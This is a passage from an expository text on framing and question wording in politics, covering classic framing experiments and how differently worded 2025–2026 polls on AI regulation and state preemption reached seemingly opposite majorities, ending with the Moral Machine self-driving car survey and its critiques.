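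This counts against issue ownership, at least in the simple form where candidates avoid each other's issues. It counts less clearly against Riker, whose principles are about themes. If one candidate says a data centre will bring jobs and the other says it will raise electricity bills, a researcher counting issues could record both as discussing data centres, even though each has kept to a winning theme and ignored the other's. The principles also describe a sequence in which both sides may try a theme before one gives it up, and totals for a whole campaign would hide that sequence. A proper test of Riker would have to follow each theme week by week alongside polls on who was winning it.

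Candidates may also be unable to avoid an issue. When most voters name the economy as the country's biggest problem, as they did in November 2008, a candidate who refuses to discuss it looks evasive. A campaign can try to raise w for the issue it prefers, but events and the opposing campaign also change the weights.

Voters do not necessarily learn anything when opposing candidates discuss the same issue. A study of presidential advertising in 2000 and 2004, described in an LSE blog article (2014), found that such overlap was as likely to harm citizens as to help them. People with little interest in politics seemed to get confused by it, and they believed misinformation more easily.

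In 2000, Bush and Al Gore described their policies in such similar terms that very few voters knew where either man stood, according to *Rhetorical Convergence and Issue Knowledge in the 2000 Presidential Election*. The study argues that this hurt Gore, because his positions were more popular and many people didn't realise they agreed with him. That would make blurring the differences a clever heresthetic move by Bush, much like L matching R on the airport. But this conclusion assumes that better-informed voters would have moved to Gore. Lenz's evidence on Social Security, from the same election, suggests that many of Bush's supporters would have changed their minds about the policy instead.

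## How far can wording and framing change expressed preferences?

A campaigner who has got people thinking about the airport still has to decide how to describe it. Researchers use "framing" for two ways of doing this. Equivalence framing means describing logically identical options in different words, as when a surgeon speaks of a 90 per cent chance of survival instead of a 10 per cent chance of death. Emphasis framing means stressing some considerations about an option and leaving out others, for example by talking about the jobs an airport brings and not the noise.

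Only equivalence framing plainly leads people to break a rule of consistency. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, call this rule invariance. It requires that a preference between two options not depend on how they are described. A patient who accepts surgery when told of 90 per cent survival but refuses it when told of 10 per cent mortality breaks the rule, because both figures describe the same risk. Someone who likes an airport after hearing about jobs but dislikes it after hearing about noise does not break the rule, because they were considering different things each time, perhaps with different information.

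### The disease problem

In the standard example, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine that a disease was expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read descriptions of the programmes in terms of lives saved, and another group of 155 read descriptions in terms of deaths.

| Description | Certain option | Chose it (%) | Risky option | Chose it (%) |
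|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people are saved | 72 | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 that nobody is | 28 |
| Deaths | 400 people die | 22 | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 that all 600 do | 78 |

The two rows describe the same programmes, yet the majority preference reversed. Tversky and Kahneman explained this by supposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, and that each additional life matters a little less than the one before. For illustration, if the size of a gain or loss grows with the square root of the number of lives, saving 200 for certain is worth about 14 and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth about 8, so people prefer the certain option. When the programmes are described in terms of deaths, 400 certain deaths count as a loss of 20 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths counts as a loss of about 16, so people prefer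 the gamble.

The effect has replicated well, though it is smaller than first reported. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the problem with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found an effect of about 0.6 standard deviations, roughly half the original. The gap between the two descriptions was nearly 30 percentage points instead of 50. Anton Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis of 136 papers on risky choices found an average effect of about 0.3 standard deviations, but many of those experiments had altered the problem.

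The two descriptions may not mean the same thing to readers. "200 people are saved" doesn't say what happens to the other 400, so a reader could take it to mean that at least 200 are saved. In *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?*, David Mandel (2014) found that the effect disappeared when the certain options specified "exactly" 200 or 400. Other researchers have since removed the ambiguity in different ways and still found an effect, so the ambiguity probably explains some of the 50-point difference but not all of it.

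It also has less force against a medical example in Tversky and Kahneman's later article. People chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer after reading either how many of 100 patients would live or how many would die at each stage. Of those given survival figures, 18 per cent chose radiation, which carries no immediate risk of death, compared with 44 per cent of those given mortality figures. The wording affected experienced doctors no less than patients.

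A description can also divide one decision into two. In another of the 1981 problems, 150 people made a pair of choices:

- a sure gain of $240 (chosen by 84 per cent) or a 25 per cent chance of gaining $1,000
- a sure loss of $750 or a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000 (chosen by 87 per cent)

Nearly three-quarters of people took both popular options, which together give a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The two unpopular options combine to give a 25 per cent chance of winning $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman added up the figures and offered the two combinations to another group, everyone chose the better one. People could see what they wanted only after someone had combined the choices, unlike in the bills and ballots where bundling hid what people wanted.

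### "Forbid", "not allow" and "welfare"

Survey researchers had found something similar forty years earlier. In 1941 Donald Rugg reported how two comparable samples of Americans answered a question about public speeches against democracy. One sample was asked whether the United States should "forbid" such speeches, and the other whether it should "allow" them.

| Wording | Against permitting speeches (%) | For permitting them (%) | No opinion (%) |
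|---|---|---|---|
| "Forbid" | 46 | 39 | 15 |
| "Allow" | 62 | 21 | 17 |

Forbidding something and not allowing it have the same legal effect, but "forbid" sounds harsher. Hans-Jürgen Hippler and Norbert Schwarz argued in 1986 that people without strong views hesitate to take either action, so they say no whether they are asked about forbidding or allowing something. If so, the gap between the two wordings comes from people without firm views, not from people with contradictory convictions. Klein and colleagues repeated this experiment too, and found a larger effect than Rugg had.

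Other pairs of words are less clearly equivalent. In American surveys from the 1980s that Kenneth Rasinski analysed in 1989, about 20 per cent of people said the country spent too little on "welfare", while about 65 per cent said it spent too little on "assistance to the poor". The two terms mean roughly the same thing, but "welfare" brings to mind particular programmes and, for many Americans, an unflattering picture of the people who use them. Someone who favours free school meals and dislikes cash benefits could consistently say that the country spends too little on assistance to the poor but not on welfare. The 45-point gap therefore reflects both the words' different connotations and a difference in what people thought the question was about.

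Connotation also affects some people more than others. Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz (2011), in *"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?*, found that 60 per cent of Republicans thought "climate change" was real but only 44 per cent thought "global warming" was. Among Democrats the figure was about 87 per cent with either term. A pollster could therefore make the parties look somewhat further apart or closer together by choosing which term to use.

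### Emphasis as a change in weights

Emphasis framing needs a different explanation, because it changes which considerations people use. Political scientists usually start from the expectancy-value model, in which an attitude is the sum of each consideration's evaluation times its weight:

attitude = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + …

Here v is how good or bad the option looks on one consideration, and w is how much that consideration counts. The weights add up to 1.

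A woman deciding whether a hate group should be allowed to hold a rally might rate it, on a scale from −5 to 5, at +4 for free speech and −3 for public order. If the two count equally, her attitude is 4 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.5 = +0.5, and she narrowly favours allowing it. A report about the risk of violence might raise the weight of public order to 0.7. Her attitude is then 4 × 0.3 − 3 × 0.7 = −0.9, and she opposes the rally. A report about the right to speak might instead raise the weight of free speech to 0.7, which makes her attitude +1.9. She changes sides when the weight of free speech crosses 3/7, or about 0.43.

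She can switch only because her two evaluations have opposite signs. If she scored the rally −1 for free speech and −3 for public order, no change in weights could make her favour it. Likewise, R could never win over the voters on L's side of both issues by talking about the airport.

Ordinary persuasion would change v instead. Suppose she learns that the police can easily keep the crowds apart, and her evaluation on public order rises from −3 to −1. Even with a weight of 0.7 on order, her attitude is now 4 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.7 = +0.5. A message might change both v and the weights, and we could not tell from her final answer which had changed.

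### The Ku Klux Klan on the local news

*Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance* (Nelson, Clawson and Oxley, 1997) reports the best-known experiment in this literature. Participants watched one of two local television stories about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One story treated the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a disruption of public order. People who saw the free speech story were more willing to tolerate the Klan. A second experiment, with a simulated electronic news service, gave the same result.

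Nelson and colleagues also looked at why the stories had different effects. How important people thought public order was depended on which story they had watched. The study found no sign that the stories worked by bringing certain ideas to the front of people's minds, which is how many researchers had explained priming. The free speech and public order ideas were about equally accessible whichever story people had watched. The viewers seem to have judged what mattered in this case, which takes more thought than an idea coming to mind.

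Changing the wording of a survey question can produce very large differences in the answers. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault asked people whether they would allow a hate group to hold a rally (*The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, 2004). When the question mentioned the importance of free speech, 85 per cent said yes, but when it mentioned the risk of violence, only 45 per cent did. On those figures, at least two people in five have no opinion about the rally that doesn't depend on the last consideration they heard.

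### Sources, rivals and conversation

The same researchers then let people hear both sides, which is common in politics but rare in framing experiments. These people mostly chose the position that fitted their existing values. In the example, reminders about both speech and order would push both weights up, but because the weights must add up to 1, the reminders would largely offset each other and the woman would be back near +0.5.

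Rival frames do not always cancel out, however. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested many combinations of arguments about a plan to limit urban growth. They first had other people rate each argument's strength. Preserving open space was a strong argument for the plan and higher housing costs a strong one against it, while doubts about voters' competence to decide such things were weak. Two strong arguments on opposite sides roughly balanced, but a strong argument beat a weak one, and the weak one sometimes pushed people further towards the other side. An argument's strength mattered much more than repetition.

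This is encouraging if strong arguments are good ones. But Chong and Druckman measured strength by how effective people found an argument, so a false claim about crime could easily score higher than a true one about sewage. Competition therefore protects people less from a persuasive manipulator than from one who would otherwise go unopposed.

A frame's effect also depends on its source. In *On the Limits of Framing Effects* (2001), Druckman attributed the same arguments about aid to the poor either to Colin Powell, a widely respected general, or to the talk-show host Jerry Springer. In a second experiment, he attributed articles about a Klan rally to either the New York Times or the National Enquirer, a supermarket tabloid. The framing worked when the source was credible but had no clear effect otherwise. *Who Said What?* (Hartman and Weber, 2009), which also used a Klan rally, suggests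 that framing works better when the source shares the reader's ideology, though the evidence was mixed when people heard competing frames at the same time.

Conversation can also undo a framing effect if it includes people who saw a different frame. In *Framing and Deliberation*, Druckman and Kjersten Nelson (2003) gave people articles about campaign finance reform that stressed either free speech or the influence of special interests. Some participants then discussed the issue in small groups. The framing effect disappeared in groups whose members had read different articles but survived in groups where everyone had read the same one. A strongly partisan voter may not have friends who read something different, and so would lack this protection.

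### How long do the effects last?

When Druckman and Nelson questioned their participants again about ten days later, the effect of the articles had disappeared. In *Getting Real*, Sophie Lecheler and Claes de Vreese (2011) found that effects lasted longer. They tested Dutch participants after 15 minutes, a day, a week or two weeks, and some of the effect remained at two weeks. It persisted most among people with moderate political knowledge.

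Messages in a real campaign also arrive one after another. In a 2010 study, Chong and Druckman separated competing messages by days or weeks and found that the most recent one often had the most influence, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who had formed a definite opinion when they first heard about the issue were harder to persuade later.

The rapid decay of framing effects is reassuring about public opinion over a year, but less so about a vote. Magnuson needed his colleagues to think about the Senate's powers only until the roll call, and a campaign that can choose its timing needs a frame to last only from the weekend until Tuesday's election.

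### How big are framing effects overall?

*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing. Overall, framing had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. Its effects were small when people encountered competing frames.

By the usual convention, a medium effect is about half a standard deviation and a small one about a fifth. With a medium effect, the average person who saw the frame would be more favourable than about 69 per cent of those who had not. With a small effect the figure is about 58 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected if the frame had no effect. Amsalem and Zoizner conclude that politicians can influence citizens by framing issues, but that this power is limited. The result for behaviour matters most here because heresthetic works through votes.

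### From the laboratory to an election

A typical framing experiment gives people one message, makes sure they read it and asks for their opinion within minutes. This is a good way to test whether a frame can change an answer, but it is much weaker evidence of how often frames do so in politics, where people pay less attention and also hear opposing messages. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman found that campaign contact had an average effect of about zero on people's choice of candidate across 49 field experiments.

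People also choose what to watch. In the experiments Kevin Arceneaux and Martin Johnson describe in *Changing Minds or Changing Channels?* (2013), partisan news had much weaker effects when participants could switch to an entertainment programme. The people it would have influenced were often the ones who switched. Those who seek out a partisan source mostly agree with it already.

In a 2020 field experiment, reported in *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (2022), Broockman and Kalla paid regular viewers of the conservative channel Fox News to watch CNN instead for a month. The viewers learned different facts and changed some of their opinions, which suggests that regularly watching one channel does influence what people know and think. But most went back to Fox when the payments stopped, and two months later the changes had largely faded. The two channels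 also covered different events, so the experiment measured much more than framing.

Laboratory experiments can also understate the effect of a frame. If the public has heard about free speech for weeks, one more article will add little, and an experimenter may wrongly conclude that the frame has no effect. Druckman and Thomas Leeper call this earlier exposure pretreatment. Because of it, experiments on familiar issues may understate what earlier campaigns achieved, while experiments on obscure ones probably overstate what a new campaign could do.

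Surveys outside the laboratory have a different weakness, because politicians follow opinion as well as lead it. Lawrence Jacobs and Robert Shapiro (1994) showed that John F. Kennedy's 1960 campaign used private polls to decide which issues to stress. If a candidate picks a frame that already appeals to voters, the frame and public opinion will match even if the frame changed nobody's mind. Daniel Hopkins's study of the 2009–10 American health care debate, when opponents warned of government "death panels", found that politicians' rhetoric had a real but limited influence.

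Party labels may matter more than either side's choice of argument. Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) gave Americans strong and weak arguments about oil drilling and immigration, along with the parties' positions. When told that the parties were close together, people tended to side with the stronger argument. When told that the parties were far apart, people followed their own party even if it had the weaker argument, and felt more confident in their opinions.

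### Which framing effects are heresthetic?

The test from the start was whether a manoeuvre would still work if everyone's beliefs and values stayed fixed. Equivalence framing passes easily, because people who read about 400 deaths learned nothing that those who read about 200 survivors could not work out. Yet it fits awkwardly into Riker's theory, which assumes that voters have consistent preferences and that the heresthetician rearranges the choices around them. In the disease problem, preferences change even though the options stay the same. If many voters are like this, an official who drafts a referendum question has a power over them that he would not have over Riker's three voters with their consistent rankings. In Rugg's samples, a clear majority would not "allow" the speeches, but fewer than half would "forbid" them.

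Emphasis framing is harder to classify. In the expectancy-value model it changes only w, which would make it the same sort of move as Magnuson's, but experiments suggest that it often works more like argument. Druckman found that a frame's effect depended on who delivered it. That shouldn't happen if a frame is only a reminder, since the National Enquirer can remind people of free speech as well as the New York Times can. Nelson and colleagues found that framing changed how important people thought public order was, and not merely how readily they thought of it. Both findings make sense if people treat a frame as advice about what ought to count, and take that advice only from a source they trust.

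Many of these experiments also introduce new facts. An article that stresses the danger of a rally will usually describe some violence, which gives readers a reason to think less of the rally as well as to give safety more weight. Thomas Leeper and Rune Slothuus argue in *Can Citizens Be Framed?* (2015) that such information explains more of the change in opinion than emphasis does. If they are right, much of what researchers have counted as framing is rhetoric. The purest heresthetic in this literature would then be the least conspicuous, a change from "allow" to "forbid" in a question whose wording nobody disputed.

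## Why do polls on AI regulation disagree?

In November 2025, while Republicans in Congress were trying to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill, two polls appeared to find opposite majorities. In the *National Tracking Poll* (2025), which Morning Consult conducted for the technology industry group TechNet, 71 per cent of voters preferred one national AI policy to 50 state policies. In the *Poll* that YouGov conducted with the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that promotes marriage and family life, 57 per cent opposed blocking states from regulating AI and 19 per cent supported it.

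| | TechNet | Institute for Family Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1,978 registered voters | 1,000 voters |
| Proposition | "A single national development policy" or 50 states "mandating their own" | Adding a provision to a military spending bill that would "block states from regulating" AI |
| Choices | One or the other, "even if neither is exactly right" | Support, oppose or unsure |
| Result | 71–29, then 75–25 when asked again | 19 support, 57 oppose, 24 unsure |

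The polls treated undecided voters differently, but that does not explain the reversal. Among the Institute's voters who gave a view, 75 per cent opposed the provision and 25 per cent supported it, the exact reverse of TechNet's second result. TechNet's forced choice does not show how many people have no firm view, however. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52 per cent of respondents said the federal government should take the lead on regulating AI, 15 per cent said the states should and 33 per cent were not sure. Among those who chose, 78 per cent wanted federal leadership, so TechNet's majority is probably real, though less firm than it appears.

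The order of TechNet's questions also favoured a national policy. Before voters first made the choice, they were asked how worrying it would be if China won the AI race, and whether a single national standard was important for keeping the country competitive. They then answered a dozen more questions, nearly all about the drawbacks of state laws. Only one mentioned an argument on the other side, that federal regulation is too slow. When voters made the choice again, support for a national policy had risen by just four points. The questions before the first choice may have raised support by more, but we cannot tell, because every voter polled saw them.

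The Institute's mention of a military bill probably had little effect on the result, although voters could have objected to the provision's place in that bill rather than to the provision itself. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) reports an earlier question about legislation to block state regulation for ten years, which did not mention a military bill. The result was almost the same, with 55 per cent opposed, 18 per cent in favour and 27 per cent unsure. The proposition itself is therefore the most likely explanation.

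### How one voter can join both majorities

Consider a voter who ranks three arrangements in this order:

1. National rules replace state rules.
2. States make their own rules.
3. Nobody makes any rules, because Congress has blocked the states and passed nothing instead.

TechNet's question compares the first arrangement with the second, so this voter chooses a national policy. The Institute's question doesn't mention national rules, so the same voter, with the same ranking, may take it as a choice between the second and the third and oppose the provision.

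If the two polls describe the same public, at least 28 per cent of voters must have held both majority views, because 71 and 57 add up to 128. The true figure may be much higher. In June 2026, AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) offered 1,007 likely voters a middle option:

| View | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| States should be allowed to regulate AI until Congress passes a law | 50 |
| States should be allowed to set their own AI rules | 20 |
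| States should not be allowed to regulate AI | 16 |
| Not sure | 14 |

Suppose these people had answered TechNet's question. If everyone in the first and third rows chose a national policy and the unsure voters split evenly, a national policy would win by 73 to 27. On the Institute's question, the same people would oppose a block on state laws by 70 to 16. A single set of opinions could therefore produce both results. The calculation is only an illustration, since the poll came seven months later and a compromise option can attract people who have not thought much about the subject.

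A third poll from the same week complicates this explanation. Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), from a progressive campaign group, put several versions of the question to likely voters:

| Proposition | For state rules (%) | Against (%) | Not sure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bill would stop states from passing their own AI laws | 52 | 35 | 12 |
| States could add to a federal minimum, or a single national standard would bar additions | 53 | 34 | 13 |
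| States could still add rules if Congress passed a minimum standard | 56 | 31 | 14 |

The promise of a federal standard did not win over voters who disliked preemption, which suggests that their main objection was not the lack of a replacement for state laws. Many seem to want both levels of government to make rules. In Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025), 73 per cent of voters said they did. Even in TechNet's poll, 70 per cent agreed that national standards would be crucial and "can still allow states to address concerns" about their own residents.

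A single national standard had 71 per cent support when the alternative was 50 separate policies, but only 34 per cent when the alternative was a federal minimum that states could build on. TechNet's main question did not offer a federal minimum with state additions, so voters who wanted one may have picked a national policy as the closest option. A pollster who decides which options to offer has some of the power of a chair who sets an agenda.

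Demand Progress's question order was no more neutral than TechNet's. Its poll began by asking whether technology companies could be trusted on safety and had too much influence over AI policy. Later, it told Democrats that the bill came mainly from Donald Trump and some Republicans. Only about two-thirds of the original 2,257 voters answered the last two questions in the table. These problems make the size of the majority for state additions uncertain, but they alone seem unlikely to halve support for a single standard.

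### How sponsors describe their results

In its summary, TechNet says that the "vast majority" of Americans think state and local authorities should not set security standards for AI. But the 68 per cent of voters it polled had agreed with a statement that these authorities "should not set national security standards". Dropping the word "national" extends the claim to a state's rules for its own hospitals or schools. The original statement is much easier to accept, since few people expect a town council to set national security policy. It also began with the claim that local authorities "may not have the knowledge" to find security weaknesses, so some voters may have been agreeing mainly with that.

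The Institute for Family Studies has also overstated a result. In its *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin*, voters said whether Congress should give higher priority to preventing state laws "that could burden tech companies and slow industry growth" or to protecting children from harms "such as addiction, sexual exploitation, and suicide". Ninety per cent chose protecting children.

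The Institute rightly showed the two answers in random order, but Congress could pursue both goals, and someone who supports preemption could easily rank child safety first. Yet Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, count this survey among three that found "overwhelming bipartisan opposition" to preemption. Their own survey provides better evidence for the Institute's position than the 90 per cent figure does. They tried to write neutral questions, and 62 per cent of voters said states should be free to regulate the use of AI in businesses and at home.

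Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, got two different figures from the same 1,022 voters. 59 per cent opposed the ten-year moratorium in the 2025 budget bill when asked about it directly, but 81 per cent agreed that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". The second question presented the campaign's argument and invited people to agree. A reader who saw only that figure would overestimate opposition by about 20 points.

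Loaded wording does not always produce unusual results. In June 2026 The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which opposes preemption, reported a poll of Jay Obernolte's constituents in California. The poll described his proposal as an effort to "weaken" the state's laws on catastrophic risks from AI, and 56 per cent opposed it, about the same share as the Institute found nationally with plainer wording. But Obernolte's district elected a Republican, so fewer people there might have opposed the proposal if the wording had been plainer.

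### What does regulation compete with?

Regulation can look more or less popular depending on what people would have to give up for it. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters compared three approaches in pairs:

| Pair | First option (%) | Second option (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards or no regulation | 78 | 8 |
| Required safeguards or a temporary ban on more powerful AI | 66 | 21 |
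| A temporary ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63 | 17 |

Required safeguards are the Condorcet winner, and there is no cycle. But a group that wanted a ban could publish only the last row and announce that 63 per cent of voters agreed with it. Support for the ban falls to 21 per cent when safeguards are also an option. Support for a ban on local data centres similarly fell from 57 to 38 per cent when the alternative included rules for AI.

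The descriptions probably also raised support for the safeguards option. Respondents were told that this option would stop AI from being used to make biological weapons, while the unregulated option would put all legal responsibility on users. Across eight questions with different wording and alternatives, support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 per cent. The lowest figure came from a question that gave arguments on both sides, including the argument that government testing could slow American AI development.

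Opponents of regulation more often warn about falling behind China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard 2026) describes a Politico poll from five months later, in which 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but people were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk. People may find it easier to accept stricter rules than to agree to slow down, although opinion could also have changed between the polls.

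Both results are consistent with voters caring about China. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 71 per cent prioritised keeping AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, while 17 per cent prioritised giving developers freedom to innovate. Voters favour national advantage over developers' freedom, but support for it is lower when the alternative is safety.

The free speech group FIRE (2026) found that 72 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about the everyday use of AI, and that the same share were concerned about government regulation of human expression that uses AI. So at least 44 per cent had both worries. A poll that asked about only one of them would make the public look either eager for regulation or afraid of it.

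In another poll, FIRE found that 60 per cent of voters considered AI-generated content a greater threat to elections than government regulation of it. But when voters had to choose between stopping deceptive content and protecting free speech, 47 per cent chose free speech and 37 per cent chose stopping deceptive content. FIRE concluded that Americans are "more concerned" about the government using AI rules to silence dissent. The second result gives this conclusion some support, but the first is evidence against it. Voters might think, without contradiction, that AI content is the bigger danger and that censorship is the wrong remedy.

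### What stays the same

Nearly every poll, including those by organisations with no obvious stake in the answer, finds that most Americans want more regulation of AI. In early 2026, Annenberg, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, found that 65 per cent thought the government had done too little, rising to 68 per cent that summer. Only 8 per cent thought it had done too much, both times. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), based on live telephone interviews, found in March 2026 that 74 per cent thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69 per cent a year earlier.

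Other wordings give similar figures. In Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025), 68 per cent wanted regulation to protect public safety and 61 per cent wanted it to protect economic stability. Demand Progress found that 68 per cent of voters worried more about too little AI regulation than too much. When asked about business in general, 45 per cent of the same voters worried more about too much regulation and 44 per cent about too little, so their answer on AI did not simply reflect a liking for regulation.

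The argument that regulation could harm innovation does not seem to eliminate this majority. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that people were receptive to the argument, but most members of both parties still favoured five proposals for regulating AI.

A poll's percentages can stay steady even when many individuals change their answers. Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. The correlation between their two answers was 0.64 on AI's expected effect on the country and 0.55 on building data centres nearby, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position. Correlations of this size indicate real opinions that can still change. Annenberg did not report a correlation for regulation itself.

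The public also seems surer about how much regulation there should be than about who should do it. In Annenberg's first survey, only 1 per cent were unsure whether the government had done too little, while 33 per cent were unsure whether the federal government or the states should lead. Part of that difference may come from how the survey presented the "not sure" option. But if many people have no settled view about federalism and AI, that would help explain why the results of the preemption polls depend so heavily on wording.

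### Experiments on wording

Polls by different firms also differ in their samples and dates, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the wording. A better test would randomly give half of one sample TechNet's question and the other half the Institute's. Neither organisation did this, but TechNet seems to have run a smaller test by splitting its sample between two versions of a statement about who should control AI development for the rest of the country.

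| Who should not have control | Agree (%) | Disagree (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "Individual states" | 64 | 17 |
| "Large states like California or Texas" | 60 | 23 |

The difference in agreement could be chance, but the six-point rise in disagreement is less likely to be. Naming California and Texas may have reminded some people of a state whose laws they like. Both versions still produced a large majority, so this change in wording mattered far less than offering voters a federal minimum.

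In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested whether messages about AI's environmental effects changed support for regulation. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a positive message, a negative message or nothing. The positive message described how AI could save energy in buildings, and the negative one stressed how much energy AI uses. Participants then answered questions on scales from −100 to 100.

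| Average score | Positive message | No message | Negative message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will help the environment | 29 | 9 | −21 |
| Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | 37 | 42 | 47 |

The messages moved beliefs by 50 points but support for regulation by only about 10, and the drop after the positive message was not statistically clear. Even people who had just read about AI's benefits favoured stricter rules on average. Battiston and colleagues' statements about AI and jobs also moved support for political intervention by only a few points.

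Changing the policy made a bigger difference. The positive message raised support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15 points, probably because the message was about saving energy in buildings. Whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message made almost no difference. The messages contained facts new to many readers, so the experiment measured persuasion as well as emphasis.

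A conjoint experiment shows people pairs of complete proposals, rather than two slogans, and varies the proposals' features at random to estimate how much each one affects people's choices. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used this method with 14,239 people in seven countries. Each proposal favoured either safety or innovation, relied on either governments or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. Before choosing, people read a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks in the workplace, policing or war.

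A focus on safety raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points, from about 44 to 56 per cent. The other two features had only about a quarter of that effect. Features were assigned at random, so about half the pairs probably had the same objective, which partly explains why the gap looks small beside those in the polls. If half did, safety won roughly 62 per cent of the time when the objectives differed. That margin is still smaller than in the AI Policy Institute's poll, where voters preferred a focus on safety review to one on AI opportunity by 69 to 19, but the poll question described specific dangers such as cyberattacks and nuclear attacks.

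US respondents clearly preferred safety and favoured government over company control, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. The study did not compare federal with state regulation, so its results can't settle the argument about preemption. But they suggest that the general preference for safety is not just a product of one-sided questions.

### What do people mean by "AI"?

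Even when a question is carefully balanced, respondents may not be thinking about the same thing. Second Raven tested this in *What Do People Really Think About AI?* by asking 500 American adults whether products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks. Half agreed and 20 per cent disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked what they had pictured. Most had thought of tools such as ChatGPT, but others had thought of search engines, fitness trackers, medical devices or something futuristic.

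Their answers varied even more with whether they had considered society as well as individuals. Among people who thought only about AI's effects on individuals, 62 per cent agreed that AI has more benefits than drawbacks and 10 per cent disagreed. Among the 36 per cent who also considered society, 31 per cent agreed and 39 per cent disagreed. Second Raven concludes that what people had in mind entirely determined their answers. But nobody assigned them which effects to consider, and people who already disliked AI may have been more likely to mention lost jobs or surveillance. A pollster could test the explanation by asking a random half of the sample about AI's effects on their own lives and the other half about its effects on society.

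FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes an attempt to give people a shared definition of AI. In a pilot survey of 250 Americans, some defined AI as computation and others as a sentient, independent being. Everyone then read one of five short definitions that described AI as a way of finding patterns in large amounts of data. Afterwards, 21 per cent said their understanding had changed, and the two most effective definitions made people focus less on AI as conscious. But the survey had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from answering the same questions twice. The pilot also did not measure which laws people wanted. Someone who stops picturing a conscious machine might worry less about losing control of AI but more about the companies that collect the data.

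## Can question wording change which values people seem to want in AI?

Pollsters ask people how governments should regulate AI. Researchers and AI companies also ask how AI systems should behave, and companies sometimes use the answers to train their models. The best-known survey of this kind was about self-driving cars, and some of its results disappeared when other researchers added one more option.

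### Whom should a self-driving car spare?

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes a website that showed visitors a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. The car could stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of people and their age, sex, fitness and social status. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

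In Awad and colleagues' conjoint analysis, young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones, so the young survived about three times in four. Visitors also favoured women, fit people and people of high status, though less strongly. Germany's official ethics rules for automated driving, by contrast, forbid distinctions based on personal features such as age.

But visitors could not say that a car should ignore such features. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, randomly gave 2,352 people in the United States and Britain one of two versions of a simpler survey. The first asked, for example, whether cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. The second added the option of treating the lives of both groups equally. In the first version 87.7 per cent chose to save women, and in the second 97.9 per cent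 chose equal treatment.

If the two groups had similar opinions, at least 85 per cent of people would save women when forced to choose, but would rather the car did not consider sex at all. TechNet's forced choice between national and state rules had the same flaw.

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad and colleagues objected that the first two options contained the word "kill" and the third did not. An equally accurate description of equal treatment would be that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had partly dealt with this in a second study, whose third option was to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for sex (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8) and status (84.7). But on half of the questions, support for equal treatment was 16 to 27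 points lower than in the first study, and 53.1 per cent now preferred to spare the law-abiding. The second study used a different sample, so the new wording may not explain the whole drop.

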